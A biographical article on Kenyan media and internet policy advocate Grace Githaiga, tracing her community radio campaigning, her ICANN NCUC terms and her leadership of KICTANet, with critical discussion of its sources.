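# Grace Githaiga: from community radio in Kenya to leading KICTANet

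## Education and community radio work in Kenya

Grace Githaiga is a Kenyan advocate on media and internet policy and the chief executive of the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet). Before she worked on internet policy, she spent more than a decade helping Kenyan communities set up their own radio stations and pressing the government to let them broadcast.

ICEGOV's *Grace Githaiga*, a speaker page from a conference on electronic government, describes KICTANet as a "multi-stakeholder platform" for people and institutions interested in information and communications technology (ICT) policy, which covers government rules and plans for telephones, broadcasting and the internet. Multistakeholder policy-making brings officials, companies, engineers, academics and civil society into the same discussion, so that a ministry hears objections to a draft law from the people it would affect. Civil society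 means organisations outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups and associations.

### Education and first years in broadcasting

According to ICANNWiki, a reference site about the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, Githaiga has a bachelor's degree in communication with a minor in community development, and a master's in international relations. The entry doesn't give the university or year for either degree. It also mentions a Humphrey fellowship and doctoral study, which were part of her later move into internet policy.

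The details of her early journalism are almost as hard to establish. Korir interviewed her in 2018 for his doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising Community Radio* (2019), which profiles her as a media producer who worked as a broadcaster in the mainstream media in the early 1990s. Elsewhere, he places her at the state broadcaster in the early 1980s, when colleagues returned from a meeting of community broadcasters in Montreal and told her about the idea of community radio. In the interview transcript, Githaiga mentions "our background in mainstream broadcasting" and a circle of broadcasters within the Kenya Association of Journalists, but she names no employer, programme or year.

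Her own order of events also makes the early 1980s hard to accept. After the Montreal trip, she says, the group called a meeting in Kenya, where the Kenyans present founded the Kenya Community Media Network (KCOMNET). The Communication Initiative's *Supporting the Growth and Development of Community Media* dates that founding to November 1995. A gap of more than ten years does not fit her account, so the 1990s seem the safer date. The claim that she worked at the state broadcaster rests on Korir's paraphrase.

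Githaiga recalls sitting through the meeting without understanding what community broadcasting was. The others chose her as coordinator anyway, and a friend who lectured at Moi University had to write the first concept paper for her.

### What makes a station a community station

The Kenyan government owns the Kenya Broadcasting Corporation (KBC) and has long interfered in its work. Commercial stations are privately owned, have paid staff and are funded by advertising. A community station belongs to a non-profit body and serves a particular group, usually the residents of one area. Local people sit on its board and help choose and make the programmes, often as volunteers, and donors provide most of the money.

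Kenyan law now contains much the same definition, which Kimani (2017) quotes in *Kenyan Community Radio*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bayreuth. A non-profit entity must fully control the station, community members must be encouraged to take part in selecting and providing programmes, and funding may come from donations, grants, sponsorships or membership fees. The "community" can also be a group with a shared interest, which is how universities get community licences for training their students.

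Many Kenyans assume that any station broadcasting in a local language is community radio, but Royal Media Services owned at least 11 local-language stations that were commercial businesses broadcasting from Nairobi. Community stations are non-profit, but Githaiga told Korir that a station may make money as long as it spends it on running the station. Finding that money is difficult because, by her account, the rules bar advertising from large companies such as Coca-Cola.

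### EcoNews Africa and Radio Mang'elete

Githaiga did much of this work through EcoNews Africa. According to The Communication Initiative's *Making Waves*, it began in Nairobi in March 1992, when representatives of non-governmental organisations wanted better ways to share information about development between communities and policy-makers. It was small, spending slightly more than $90,000 over eighteen months in 1997 and 1998, when Wagaki Mwangi ran it. Githaiga was executive director by July 2005, when a United Nations magazine quoted her under that title. Three months earlier, a newspaper had called her the coordinator of KCOMNET. The two jobs were closely linked because EcoNews housed KCOMNET's secretariat and gave it legal cover.

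EcoNews's main radio project began in 1993, when community organisations in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania asked for help starting one station each. EcoNews agreed to raise the money and provide technical help and training. Githaiga says that supporting these pilot stations was part of her job, and that the work soon differed from what she had read in books, most of which came from the World Association of Community Radio Broadcasters and dealt with Latin America, Canada and Australia.

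The Kenyan station was Radio Mang'elete, in the semi-arid Makueni District in the south-east. An association of 33 rural women's groups owns it. According to WikiEducator's *Community Media/MANG'ELETE*, the groups started as radio listening groups that exchanged information on reproductive health and farming. Before the launch, they needed rules on membership, volunteering and management. Staff went for training, and production teams began recording at least six months of programmes on subjects residents had asked for. The Swedish development agency, Sida, provided the first funding. The station went on air on 26 February 2004 (Githethwa 2018, *Community Radios Broadcasting for Peace*) and broadcasts mainly in Kamba, the local language.

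Githaiga described how the women made programmes in her interview with Korir. Few villagers had worked in radio, and she thought it unrealistic to expect them to walk into a studio and start, so the project gave the groups recorders. Each group met weekly and taped its discussion of a set topic. The station edited the tapes into an hour-long programme and gave presents to the groups that contributed most. *89.1 FM*, a journal article named after the station's frequency, describes a recording system that researchers and EcoNews set up for the same groups.

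Sida later paid for a study of what the station had changed. The Communication Initiative's *Impact Assessment of East African Community Media Project 2000* summarises the findings: less domestic violence and more girls in school after programmes on abuse, better awareness of malaria, cholera and HIV, more useful information on planting seasons and market prices, and residents readier to question their leaders. The study looked for the "most significant change" in the area, a method that works well for learning what people value but is weak at proving that the radio caused the change. It also found that the station had no routine for making sure that every part of its audience was heard, and did little to reach the most marginalised.

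Mang'elete's management was also disputed, even though 33 groups owned the station. Nguri Matu, a media scholar who helped found KCOMNET, told Korir that the women admitted one men's group, and the men then took over the running of the station. He said the government closed it after some violence, and KCOMNET sent him to settle the dispute. Githaiga attributes much of the trouble at community stations to residents believing there was money in them, after they saw staff riding in large cars and flying to meetings abroad. She was surprised to find herself listed at one point as Mang'elete's owner, apparently because she had written so many letters in support of its licence.

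Mang'elete was the first Kenyan station that a community owned and ran, but Homa Bay Community Radio, which opened on the shores of Lake Victoria in 1982, was the first to be called a community station. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, set up Homa Bay with the Kenyan government, using a 10-watt transmitter and equipment that cost under $25,000 in all. Staff of the state broadcaster, then called the Voice of Kenya, ran the station on one of the broadcaster's idle frequencies. It broadcast in Dholuo for two hours a day until the government shut it in 1984. Githethwa, KCOMNET's coordinator, calls it "primarily a government station", and both doctoral theses accept that it would not pass as community radio today. Githaiga says campaigners cited Homa Bay in their lobbying. When she spoke to Korir, she wrongly dated Mang'elete to 2002.

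### The campaign for legal recognition

Mang'elete waited about a decade for its licence because Kenyan law did not provide for community stations. KCOMNET first lobbied a government task force on media law. Githaiga remembers bringing a short, simple paper on what community radio was, expecting a small working session, and finding herself in front of the Attorney General. The task force included almost all of KCOMNET's proposals in its report, but the communications law that parliament passed in 1998 still made no provision for community stations.

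In the Mail & Guardian's *Putting community radio on the map in Africa* (2005), Githaiga complained that every station, commercial or not, paid $1,733 a year for a licence, which "locked out many prospective community radios". She later told Korir how the fee came down. At a United Nations summit in Geneva, she stepped in front of the responsible minister, John Michuki, and asked to see him at home in Nairobi. He rang her at about six one morning and met her at half past seven. He could not see why villages needed their own stations when KBC already broadcast in local languages, but he encouraged her to talk to Sammy Kirui, the head of the regulator. Kirui asked what she wanted to pay, she suggested half, and his board agreed. She later went back to say that 65,000 shillings was still too much, and the board halved the fee again.

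This is her own account, given more than a decade later, but one detail checks out fairly well. At the 2005 exchange rate, $1,733 was about 130,000 shillings, twice the figure she remembered. If both numbers refer to the same charge, the first cut came after April 2005, when Mang'elete was already on air. Her third request, to pay nothing, made no progress after Kirui left for another government post.

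In 2009 the anti-corruption organisation Global Integrity published an interview with Githaiga that presents the outcome as a victory for EcoNews, which "won national-level recognition" in 2008 legislation making community radio a third sector of the media. That legislation amended the Kenya Communications Act of 1998. The amended law took effect as the Kenya Information and Communications Act, which is why Kimani dates the recognition to 2009.

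The date is correct, but the credit should be shared more widely. Korir's interviewees describe a joint effort in which the lawyer Lawrence Mute drafted policy, KCOMNET's members lobbied, and foreign donors paid for the meetings. The interviewees were campaigners themselves, so they had good reason to think campaigning had worked. Kimani puts more emphasis on the government responding to what had already happened, since stations had been broadcasting for about five years before the law recognised them. Both accounts can be true, because lobbying got the first stations on air, and their existence then made it hard to delay creating a legal category for them.

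Global Integrity also reported that EcoNews had eight partner stations. Kimani counts nine licensed and working in Kenya in 2008, so EcoNews would have worked with nearly all of them, unless the eight included its partners in Uganda and Tanzania. The interview does not list the eight stations.

Its best-known anecdote is about a programme in a Nairobi slum called, roughly, "Things that are not going right in the community". Callers complained that people were siphoning electricity from newly installed street lights, and the police came and cut the illegal cables. This too is Githaiga's account, with no station or township named and no comment from the police. The story is plausible, since Korir's interviewees say that Koch FM, in the Nairobi slum of Korogocho, deals with local problems of this kind. One of them also said that residents had beaten presenters for things they said on air, so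 complaining about neighbours on the radio may be riskier than the street-light story suggests.

Githaiga's statement to Global Integrity that community stations were free of direct political influence was less convincing. Several stations existed because members of parliament had helped them obtain licences or money from public constituency funds, and the government's meteorological department set up five rural stations and paid their salaries. A producer at Mugambo Jwetu FM told Kimani in 2014 that county politicians expected favourable coverage and that the station had to keep resisting them. Githaiga later recalled that politicians had wanted to own Mang'elete and that a county government had wanted it as its official voice.

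### Her case for radio

Githaiga's first argument for radio was its low cost. Africa Renewal's *Community radio* (2005), a UN article, quotes her as calling radio content "cheap to create and cheap to consume". Radios run on batteries or solar power, which matters where there is no mains electricity. Africa then had one radio for every five people, compared with one telephone for every hundred. She added that because radio is spoken, people can make programmes and listen to them without being able to read.

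Githaiga also made a political argument for broadcasting in local languages. In a talk to a women's press club in November 2008, which she published in 2010 as *Women telling their stories using community radio*, she said that poor women could use community stations to name a subject such as poverty in words they understood, and then carry their concerns into national debate. Her strongest example was the Ugandan station at Kagadi, where a programme on gender violence had grown into a rapid response unit for abused women. She thought governments saw this potential, and told the Mail & Guardian that non-profit stations faced high fees because governments feared "an informed audience".

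The UN article raises two difficulties. Sylvia Biraahwa Nakabuku of the Uganda Media Women's Association had looked at radio's role in promoting better farming and concluded that people can learn only so much without a physical demonstration, so she wanted radio to support the advisers who visit farms, not replace them. The other difficulty is that few African community stations could support themselves, and projects usually ended when donor funding ran out.

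By 2018 Githaiga had come to agree with much of this, and she listed more problems of her own. She doubted that the Western model of volunteering could work in Kenya, where the typical volunteer was a school leaver who was looking for a job and needed bus fare to reach the studio. Stations trained these volunteers, and commercial rivals hired them away. A big station once took the entire staff of four new community stations. This upset her, though she thought the recruits would earn more and their leaving made room for others to learn. She was more critical of stations that tried to match commercial rivals by broadcasting around the clock and filled the hours with music. She thought four hours in the evening, when people were back from work, were enough. Despite these problems, she could point to Mang'elete, which was still on air long after its donors had gone.

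Githaiga also led the African section of the World Association of Community Radio Broadcasters, known by its French initials as AMARC. DW, the German international broadcaster, calls her the section's former president, while ICANNWiki and Korir call her its chair. These are almost certainly two titles for the same post, and neither made her head of AMARC as a whole, a job Steve Buckley held in 2005. Korir links her election to her lobbying in Kenya. None of the three sources gives dates for her term, though ICANNWiki places it before she joined KICTANet. She told Korir that she left community radio in 2009 and that people still called her for help finding donors.

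## The move into internet policy and international bodies

Githaiga did not plan to work on internet policy. "I ended up in this field just by default," she says in *A Decade of Internet Freedom in Africa* (2024), a collection of profiles from CIPESA, an organisation that works on internet policy in eastern and southern Africa. After community radio won legal recognition, she took a sabbatical to attend the University of Maryland on a Humphrey fellowship, which brings mid-career professionals from other countries to American universities. She came home wanting "new challenges" but unsure what they were, so she told people she was free for conferences, meetings and part-time work.

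Alice Munyua, the founding convenor of KICTANet, then invited her to join a study called "Women and the Dark Side of ICTs". Githaiga had been to a few KICTANet events but had never been closely involved. She accepted, and afterwards studied internet policy through courses at Diplo, which trains diplomats and officials in the subject, and at the Central European University. The profile gives no dates, but she told Korir that she left community radio in 2009. She was on the study's research team by March 2010, so the fellowship came before then.

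### The study of online abuse

Munyua started the research for a personal reason. She told Naomi Kamau, who interviewed the team about a later report, that two men had abused her because of her gender about six months after she started KICTANet in 2004. She wanted to understand why they had picked on her, and at first her own case was the only one she had.

*Women and cybercrime in Kenya*, a working document by Munyua, Mureithi and Githaiga, sets out the early plan for the study. KICTANet commissioned the work, and Canada's International Development Research Centre supported it. The team wanted to find out how common cybercrime against women was, how it affected women differently from men, what governments and regulators were doing about it, and how to get more people to act. They planned to collect their own data in and around Nairobi.

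They defined cybercrime as "any activity on the internet that offends human sensibilities", which is much too broad for a criminal law, since it would cover any rude but lawful comment. In practice they concentrated on harassment and stalking. The document explains that stalking is easier online because the stalker can live on the other side of the country, never has to face the victim, and can get strangers to do the harassing. In one Californian case, a former security guard posed as a woman who had rejected him and posted messages in her name, with her address, saying that she fantasised about rape. Men came to her door at least six times. He pleaded guilty in 1999.

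The team had very little evidence from Kenya. Munyua and colleagues say there was "virtually nothing" published on the subject for Kenya or Africa generally, and their contents list includes a literature review, a research design and a timeline, but no results chapter. Slides with the same title, by Munyua, Mureithi and Githaiga (2010) for a meeting in Nairobi on the abuse of domain names, relied mainly on cases reported to a volunteer group, Working to Halt Online Abuse, between 2000 and 2008. Women were 72.5% of the victims. Men were 49.5% of the harassers and women 28.5%, with most of the rest unknown. In 29% of cases, the stalking led to threats offline. People who contact an anti-harassment group aren't a random sample of internet users, so these figures can't show how common the problem was anywhere. The slides gave only an "initial indication" that it was happening in Kenya.

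KICTANet later published Orembo's summary of the findings, *Women and Dark Side of ICT*, which dates the study to 2010. It reports that spam, email scams, impersonation and theft of personal data were increasing, and that women and girls often did not know the risks. It also lists obstacles to dealing with these crimes: unsuitable laws, too little money, poorly trained police and lawyers, and investigators who used traditional methods on online cases. The summary gives no figures, and most of the offences it names differ from the stalking and harassment the team had set out to examine.

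KICTANet's *APC RESEARCH PROJECT* states the findings more strongly, saying the study revealed that the use of phones and the internet to stalk, abuse, traffic, intimidate and humiliate women was "rampant". The working document's introduction has almost the same list and calls the problem "palpable", before the team had described how they would collect any data. So later writers seem to have repeated an assumption as if it were a finding. The study helped bring the subject to the attention of officials and the internet industry, but it is weak evidence of how much abuse Kenyan women faced.

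The later report had more Kenyan material. It is probably the 2012 KICTANet study that GISWatch, a review of internet issues around the world, cites on stalking, sexual harassment and doctored photographs. The report's cases included well-known Kenyan women whose attackers used sexual insults. Munyua told Kamau that men in public life were more likely to be called corrupt.

Githaiga spoke to Kamau mostly about the police and the courts. One woman's case had gone to the police, but the team had seen no action on it. Prosecutors had charged people over abusive text messages, but for misusing a telecommunications device, so the charge did not address the content of the messages. Githaiga wanted more resources for the police, training for judges and support for women who reported attacks, because she thought reports were the only way to show that Kenya needed a better legal remedy. But women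 have little reason to report abuse to police who do nothing about it, so the police may have to improve before women come forward.

Munyua also wanted internet providers to take down abusive content on their own initiative. That would help some victims, but a provider that can be punished for its users' posts has a reason to delete lawful ones too. Githaiga wrote a report on the liability of internet intermediaries, the companies that carry or host what other people post. In an interview with the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), she discussed two Kenyan bills that created new kinds of liability for these companies. The consumer protection bill had already become law, while the data protection bill was still waiting for parliament.

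### Media research and a doctorate

Githaiga was also doing academic research on the media. DW lists her as a researcher with the programme Media, Empowerment and Democracy in East Africa (MEDIeA) and as a doctoral candidate at the University of Nairobi's Institute for Development Studies. ICANNWiki, citing a set of speaker biographies for 2011, adds that the doctorate was a joint programme in communication and digital inclusion with Roskilde University in Denmark. Neither page describes her MEDIeA research.

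She had the title "Dr" by January 2024, when CIPESA used it above her profile. Her thesis title, the awarding university and the year she finished remain unclear. Her election statements of 2013, 2014 and 2015 do not mention a doctorate, though the first two mention publishing on internet governance. A colleague who nominated her in October 2015 called her "Mrs. Grace Githaiga". The omissions and the "Mrs." suggest she finished later, although a friendly email is poor evidence for an academic title.

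### Three terms representing Africa at NCUC

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses, so that a web address leads to the same place from any country. It also decides which new domain endings to allow alongside .com and .org. The Noncommercial Users Constituency (NCUC) represents noncommercial users of domain names within ICANN. According to ICANN, these include charities, schools, religious groups and families with their own websites.

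Before she joined NCUC, Githaiga twice held an ICANN fellowship, which helps newcomers attend ICANN's meetings. According to ICANNWiki, she was particularly interested in the programme for new domain endings and in "variants" of addresses written in scripts other than the Latin alphabet. Variants are a problem when a script has two characters that readers treat as the same, because two different addresses can then look interchangeable.

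In December 2013 she stood for the African seat on NCUC's executive committee. Her *Statement of my candidacy to EC Africa* (2013) says Africa needed "a strong voice" in the concerns civil society raised. It also says NCUC should make the new domain endings "a social concern before going into technical issues", and look into what they cost and how more users could benefit. She did not explain what this would change, such as which fees were too high, but candidates had only 200 words for their answer on policy.

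The point about costs did not come up again. In *My statement* (2014), posted on 26 November for her second campaign, she asked NCUC more generally to "articulate users rights in all aspects". Her *Candidate Statement* (2015) repeats that answer almost word for word. A stronger African voice was the only specific aim common to all three campaigns.

She won each time by a wide margin:

| Election | Githaiga | Hago Dafalla | Lorin Ekpe | Abstentions |
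|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 106 | 37 | did not stand | 34 |
| December 2014 | 101 | 37 | 27 | 39 |
| December 2015 | 177 | 55 | did not stand | 84 |

Drake reports the 2013 figures in *2013 NCUC Election Results* (2013) and the 2015 figures in *NCUC ELECTION RESULTS* (2015). The figures are for votes rather than people, because large organisations had four votes each, small organisations two and individuals one. The first count in 2014 gave Githaiga 107 votes, but some members had voted for more than one African candidate. The chair's corrected total was 101, which is included in her thank-you message, *ELECTION RESULTS* (2014).

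She therefore served three terms, from the elections of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Tungali (2015), in *Nominating Grace Githaiga as Africa Rep at NCUC EC*, caused the confusion about the number by calling the third term her "second and last". Githaiga called it her final term, and joked that she would not be like "some Presidents from my Continent" who try to change the constitution to stay in office. NCUC's notice for the 2016 election lists her as having reached the term limit, and Ines Hfaiedh took over her seat.

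The same notice describes the job as administration, recruiting and involving members, and dealing with ICANN's staff, for a few hours a week. So the seat gave her more influence over who took part in NCUC than over domain-name policy. Most of the work she reported was recruitment. She spoke about NCUC at an African forum in Abuja and at an ICANN meeting with businesses in Nairobi, and urged civil society groups to "come home" by joining. NCUC grew quickly, from 208 eligible voters in December 2013 to 455 two years later (those who voted plus those who did not). Drake's results don't break these totals down by region, so it is hard to say how much of the growth was African, let alone how much was due to her.

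### United Nations and African Union work

Githaiga's election statements are also the main source for her work in other international bodies. Candidates write such statements to win votes, so they are better evidence that she took part than that she changed anything. But her readers followed internet policy closely, so she would have risked embarrassment by claiming a position she had never held.

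The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a United Nations meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. Kenya hosted it in 2011. In her 2013 statement, Githaiga says she was involved in organising it, as well as the Kenyan, East African and African forums, but does not describe her role. Munyua seems to have been more senior, since Kamau introduces her as chair of the global forum.

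By December 2013 Githaiga was also, by her own account, Africa's civil society representative on a United Nations working group on "enhanced cooperation". The phrase comes from a 2005 summit in Tunis, where governments could not agree on how much say they should have over the internet. Some of them took it as a promise of a new process in which states would set internet policy together, while others thought existing organisations were already doing the job. According to UNCTAD's *Fourth meeting of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC)* (2014), the General Assembly called for the group in December 2012. The following March, the chair of a UN commission on science and technology set it up with 22 governments and five members each from business, civil society, the technical and academic communities, and international organisations.

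UNCTAD's page does not name the five civil society members, so the evidence for Githaiga's membership is her own statements. In late November 2014 she wrote that she had been engaged in the group for "under a year". If that is exact, she joined only days before she first mentioned her membership, and missed the group's meeting in early November 2013. At that meeting, according to ICANN's *Further analysis needed on enhanced cooperation* (2013), members went through 69 replies to a questionnaire and looked for recommendations they could agree on.

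Digital Watch's *CSTD WG on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC)* (2014) reports that the working group's meeting in Geneva ended on 2 May 2014 without recommendations, with members still divided over equal participation for women and the roles of the different participants. A second working group met five times between September 2016 and January 2018. Its chair's report, which UNCTAD (2018) circulated, says that it failed too, because the subject was so complex and politically sensitive. UNCTAD's list of civil society members for that group does not include Githaiga. Since a group with different members also failed, it would be unfair to blame the first failure on her or her colleagues.

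In her 2013 statement, Githaiga also said that she was coordinating civil society's comments on the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection. She expected governments to sign it in January 2014, but the African Union didn't adopt it until that June. Munyua told Kamau that one of the issues was the liability of intermediaries, which Githaiga had already researched. Githaiga did not say which changes the groups asked for, and the delay alone doesn't show that their comments had any effect.

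In 2014 she and a few others from civil society met the outgoing and incoming heads of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The group offered its expertise and asked the ITU to appoint someone to deal with civil society. There is no reply from either man in Githaiga's account from a few weeks later.

In 2015, Githaiga listed more international work than in either of her earlier statements. She said she had served on the advisory board of the Global Conference on Cyberspace, which the Dutch government hosted in The Hague, and had spoken for civil society at a UNESCO conference on multistakeholder policy-making.

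Githaiga's largest claim is that the result of a discussion she chaired went to the United Nations as Africa's contribution to its review of the World Summit on the Information Society. That summit, held in two parts in 2003 and 2005, had produced the phrase "enhanced cooperation". Diplomats began the review with a "non-paper", an informal draft that lets governments react to ideas without committing themselves. KICTANet and its partners held the discussion during the 2015 African IGF to comment on this draft. In October Githaiga also spoke about human rights and security at the review's informal consultations, on behalf of the civil society organisations present.

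She wrote that "several of our contributions were reflected in the draft outcome paper". This may well be true, but she did not say which ones, and many governments and organisations were commenting on the same text, often with similar requests. Calling the session's output Africa's contribution was also generous, because it represented only the people who attended one side event. She was writing in November, while governments were still negotiating, so even a passage that came from the session could have been removed before they agreed on the final document that December.

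## Leading KICTANet as convenor and chief executive

Githaiga was an associate of KICTANet by 2013, and DW describes her with that title. By November 2015, when she was campaigning for her last term at NCUC, she was co-convenor. The convenor leads the network's discussions and activities. She was still signing emails as co-convenor in July 2019, but Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights organisation, introduced her as convenor at its 2021 forum. When KICTANet published Githaiga's remarks (2022) to the Kenya Internet Governance Forum, it gave her title as "convenor and CEO". Her title therefore changed from co-convenor to convenor between mid-2019 and 2021, but the exact date is unclear.

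In March 2025 KICTANet called her "our CEO, Dr. Grace Githaiga", and she opened the Kenyan forum that May. She probably still held the job in December 2026, but no source after May 2025 confirms it.

It is less clear when Alice Munyua, the founding convenor, stepped down. The ITU's biography of Munyua for its 160th anniversary in 2025 still calls her "the founder and convenor", but this is probably out of date, since by then she worked for Mozilla and Githaiga had used the title for years. Munyua is the most likely person to have shared the post with Githaiga, but the titles alone don't prove it.

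### The trust

KICTANet registered as a trust in 2016. Its board of trustees has a chair, a treasurer, a secretary and the convenor, who is also the chief executive. Githaiga's two titles therefore describe one job, in which she answers to the board. Ali Hussein chaired the board when he opened a KICTANet workshop on artificial intelligence.

A registered trust can also sign a grant agreement in its own name, which a loose network of email subscribers can't easily do. In August 2016, the Ford Foundation approved $50,000 for the trust to promote discussion of technology policy in Kenya over the two years from December, according to the foundation's *Kenya ICT Action Network Trust*.

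An older KICTANet profile dates the trust to 2005 and lists five founding trustees, with Munyua as convenor. The founders may have agreed on a trust in 2005 and registered it only in 2016, but the sources for these dates don't include a copy of the deed.

One of the five was Joseph Mucheru, who represented the internet providers' association. By January 2016 he was the cabinet secretary for ICT, the minister whose department KICTANet lobbied, and KICTANet gave him a wish list for his first 100 days. This account comes from *Public Participation* (Githaiga, Mwanzia and Kapiyo, 2021), a KICTANet study of public involvement in making three Kenyan technology policies and laws. With one of its founders as minister, Githaiga's network had unusually good access.

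KICTANet grew out of the consultations on the national ICT policy of March 2006, which became its best-known early success. Githaiga was still working in community radio at the time and had no part in the policy.

### How the network works

Most of KICTANet's discussion takes place on an open mailing list, which had more than 1,000 participants by 2017. Officials, company staff, lawyers and campaigners post there. The rules forbid flaming, spamming or advertising their "wares or qualifications". When a bill comes up, members share the text and argue about it, and KICTANet turns their comments into a written submission to lawmakers.

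The network also does research, holds public meetings and trains people. Its Kenya School of Internet Governance teaches internet governance online and through events with the industry. Other programmes cover online abuse of women, access for disabled people, election technology and community networks, which are small internet services run by local people. Writing in *Kenya* in January, Indeje (2025) reported Githaiga's call for stronger coalitions on digital rights. KICTANet was then working out what training human rights groups needed before they could campaign on these rights.

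KICTANet works with the state while criticising it in public, as it did over two weeks in June 2024. According to KICTANet, it spent 14 to 17 June at a Mombasa beach resort with the Senate's ICT committee. On 26 June, during protests against that year's finance bill, it joined four other organisations in condemning an internet shutdown. The same day, with support from Slovakia's development agency, it held a discussion with Githaiga on cybersecurity and data protection. This approach only works if officials keep inviting KICTANet despite its criticism.

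### The Data Protection Act 2019

The Data Protection Act is the best-documented case of Githaiga's network trying to influence a law. The act limits what companies and public bodies may do with personal information. It gives people the right to see data about themselves, object to its use and have false data corrected, and it creates a commissioner to enforce the rules.

The idea of a data protection law was already old when Githaiga became co-convenor. The ministry published a bill in 2009 and the Attorney General revised it in 2013, but the government never brought it to parliament. Civil society groups worked instead on an access to information law, which parliament passed in 2016. Before the data protection law passed, KICTANet published a policy brief, *Data Protection in Kenya*, on how a single law could replace the scattered existing rules.

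In May 2018 Senator Gideon Moi introduced a data protection bill in the Senate, and Mucheru appointed a task force to draft a rival one. On 17 July Githaiga (2018), in *KICTAnet Memorandum to the Senate on the Data Protection Bill, 2018*, told the mailing list that KICTANet had submitted its memorandum on the Senate's bill that day, and thanked the members who had suggested amendments.

The Senate never passed that bill. Senators and the ministry argued over it for about six months, and in May 2019 they agreed to add the ministry's proposals to it. But the cabinet had already approved the ministry's own bill in April. The government took that bill to the National Assembly, the other house of parliament, where it had its first reading on 4 July.

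The next morning, Grace Mutung'u, who had told KICTANet's list about the first reading, asked if anyone had an official copy of the bill. Githaiga replied that the clerk to the Assembly's ICT committee had not received one either, but expected a paper copy by Monday, "so that we can input". Another member, Magdalene Kariuki, posted the bill that afternoon. The exchange appears below a later message, Indeje's *Kenya parliament must guarantee watertight data protection law* (2019).

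On 10 July Mutung'u posted the committee's call for comments, which were due by 16 July. The committee's newspaper advertisement came out a day after the post, so list members had slightly longer to prepare than the general public, but they still had less than a week to respond to a long and technical bill.

KICTANet strongly supported the bill in its recommendations, which appear to be its July 2019 memorandum. It said the bill limited the right to privacy less than earlier versions, and it welcomed the removal of exemptions from the clause on the law's purpose. It wanted clearer rules on how people deal with the organisations that hold their data. It also warned that several clauses could hold back technology and finance companies, reduce competition and harm consumers.

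The last point may have come from a member, the consumer protection consultant Rafe Mazer. On 11 July he had asked on the list whether KICTANet would make a submission, because he wanted to comment on portability, a person's right to take their data from one company to another. Portability makes it easier to switch banks or lenders.

The committee may not have considered KICTANet's memorandum. In the National Assembly's *Report on the Consideration of the Data Protection Bill, 2019* (2019), the committee counts sixteen memoranda, which matches the number of attached submissions, excluding the task force's own paper. The attachments include submissions from Google, Mozilla, Amnesty International and others, but none from KICTANet, and the committee does not name KICTANet among the organisations it met. KICTANet's memorandum may have arrived late, or the committee may have left it out by mistake.

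The Assembly passed the bill on 7 November 2019, and the president signed it the next day. At least one important part had changed, which was how the data commissioner would be appointed. Under the earlier version, the cabinet secretary would have chosen the commissioner from candidates shortlisted by the Public Service Commission. Instead, the president nominated Immaculate Kassait and the Assembly approved her, and she became the first commissioner in November 2020. This made the post less dependent on one minister. The consultation probably helped, since according to Githaiga and colleagues, the people and organisations that commented on the bill largely agreed that the commissioner should be independent. That broad agreement also means KICTANet can't take all the credit.

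They did not get everything they wanted. In its statement *Kenya*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that the commissioner's office should be an independent constitutional commission, because a state agency is open to political and commercial pressure.

Githaiga's documented role was mostly organising. She sent out the 2018 memorandum, dealt with the committee's clerk and kept members informed. Mutung'u did at least as much to keep the list informed in July 2019, and the amendments came from several people. Githaiga may also have written or negotiated parts of the submissions, but the emails do not show it.

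### Her study of public participation

Githaiga returned to the data protection law as a researcher in a 2021 study with two co-authors. They read the public documents and interviewed people who had taken part in making the Data Protection Act, the 2018 cybercrime law and the 2019 ICT policy. They judged how open, diverse, cooperative, well-informed and accountable each process had been.

They rated data protection best on everything except cooperation. The task force had extended its first deadline, and the Assembly's committee had held meetings in six counties outside Nairobi. They also concluded that the act generally reflected what people had asked for. Their own organisation had taken part in the process, and they named KICTANet as one of three groups that had stood out for consulting widely. They acknowledged possible interviewer bias, but an outside researcher might have rated the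 process less favourably.

They were much harder on the government, and wanted at least 21 days' notice for future consultations and a law setting common rules for them. One person who commented on the data protection bill had called the time allowed "scandalous". Officials had advertised mainly in two newspapers and published the documents only in English, which shut out many Kenyans who speak Swahili or live where the papers don't reach.

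The ICT policy is the clearest example of what can go wrong. In 2016 the ministry invited outsiders to write the first draft in three working groups, and KICTANet chaired one of them. The groups met regularly, largely agreed with each other and presented their work at the Laico hotel in Nairobi that July. Then almost nothing happened in public for three years, a gap that Githaiga and her co-authors call the "post-Laico black hole". The policy that the cabinet approved in December 2019 differed significantly from the 2016 draft, and the ministry had not consulted anyone on the new version. It announced the policy on Twitter on New Year's Eve.

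They rated this process the most cooperative of the three, which is fair for the drafting in 2016. But the participants' agreement did little good once the ministry could rewrite the text alone, even though the minister was a founder of KICTANet.

The cybercrime law was the least open of the three. A government-led committee with only one known civil society member drafted it, and the Assembly later gave the public five working days to comment. According to the paper, joint pressure from outside groups still got provisions on hate speech and pornography removed. Members of parliament added other provisions during the final debate. The Bloggers Association of Kenya went to court, arguing that the public had no chance to comment on 14 of them. The High Court upheld the whole act in February 2020, and the case went to appeal.

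### The Kenya IGF and the Africa Tech Policy Summit

KICTANet also organises the Kenya IGF, the national version of the United Nations forum. The Kenyan forum's conclusions go to the regional and global forums. Githaiga opened the eighteenth edition in Nairobi on 14 May 2025, before more than 300 people.

That year the forum was part of the first Africa Tech Policy Summit, which KICTANet hosted from 12 to 16 May. Githaiga (2025), in *Kenya IGF 2025*, said the summit would promote "the harmonisation of tech policies across the continent". Different national rules make it expensive for a company to work in several African countries, and they can leave people with weaker rights in one country than in the next. Githaiga did not say in her speech which rules governments should align first.

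The week's programme included the East African IGF, a children's forum, a meeting on gig work and a workshop on how women can use technology in their campaigns. Young people could also question the data commissioner's office about privacy. This was a practical way to follow up the 2019 act, since people need to know they have rights to see and correct their data before they can use them.

Githaiga described the multistakeholder model as a way for different groups to "co-create policy frameworks" that balance economic growth with human rights. She linked it to Kenya's constitution, which makes public participation a national value. Her own study had found that officials often fell short of that value, but she was unlikely to say so in a welcome speech to an audience that included them.

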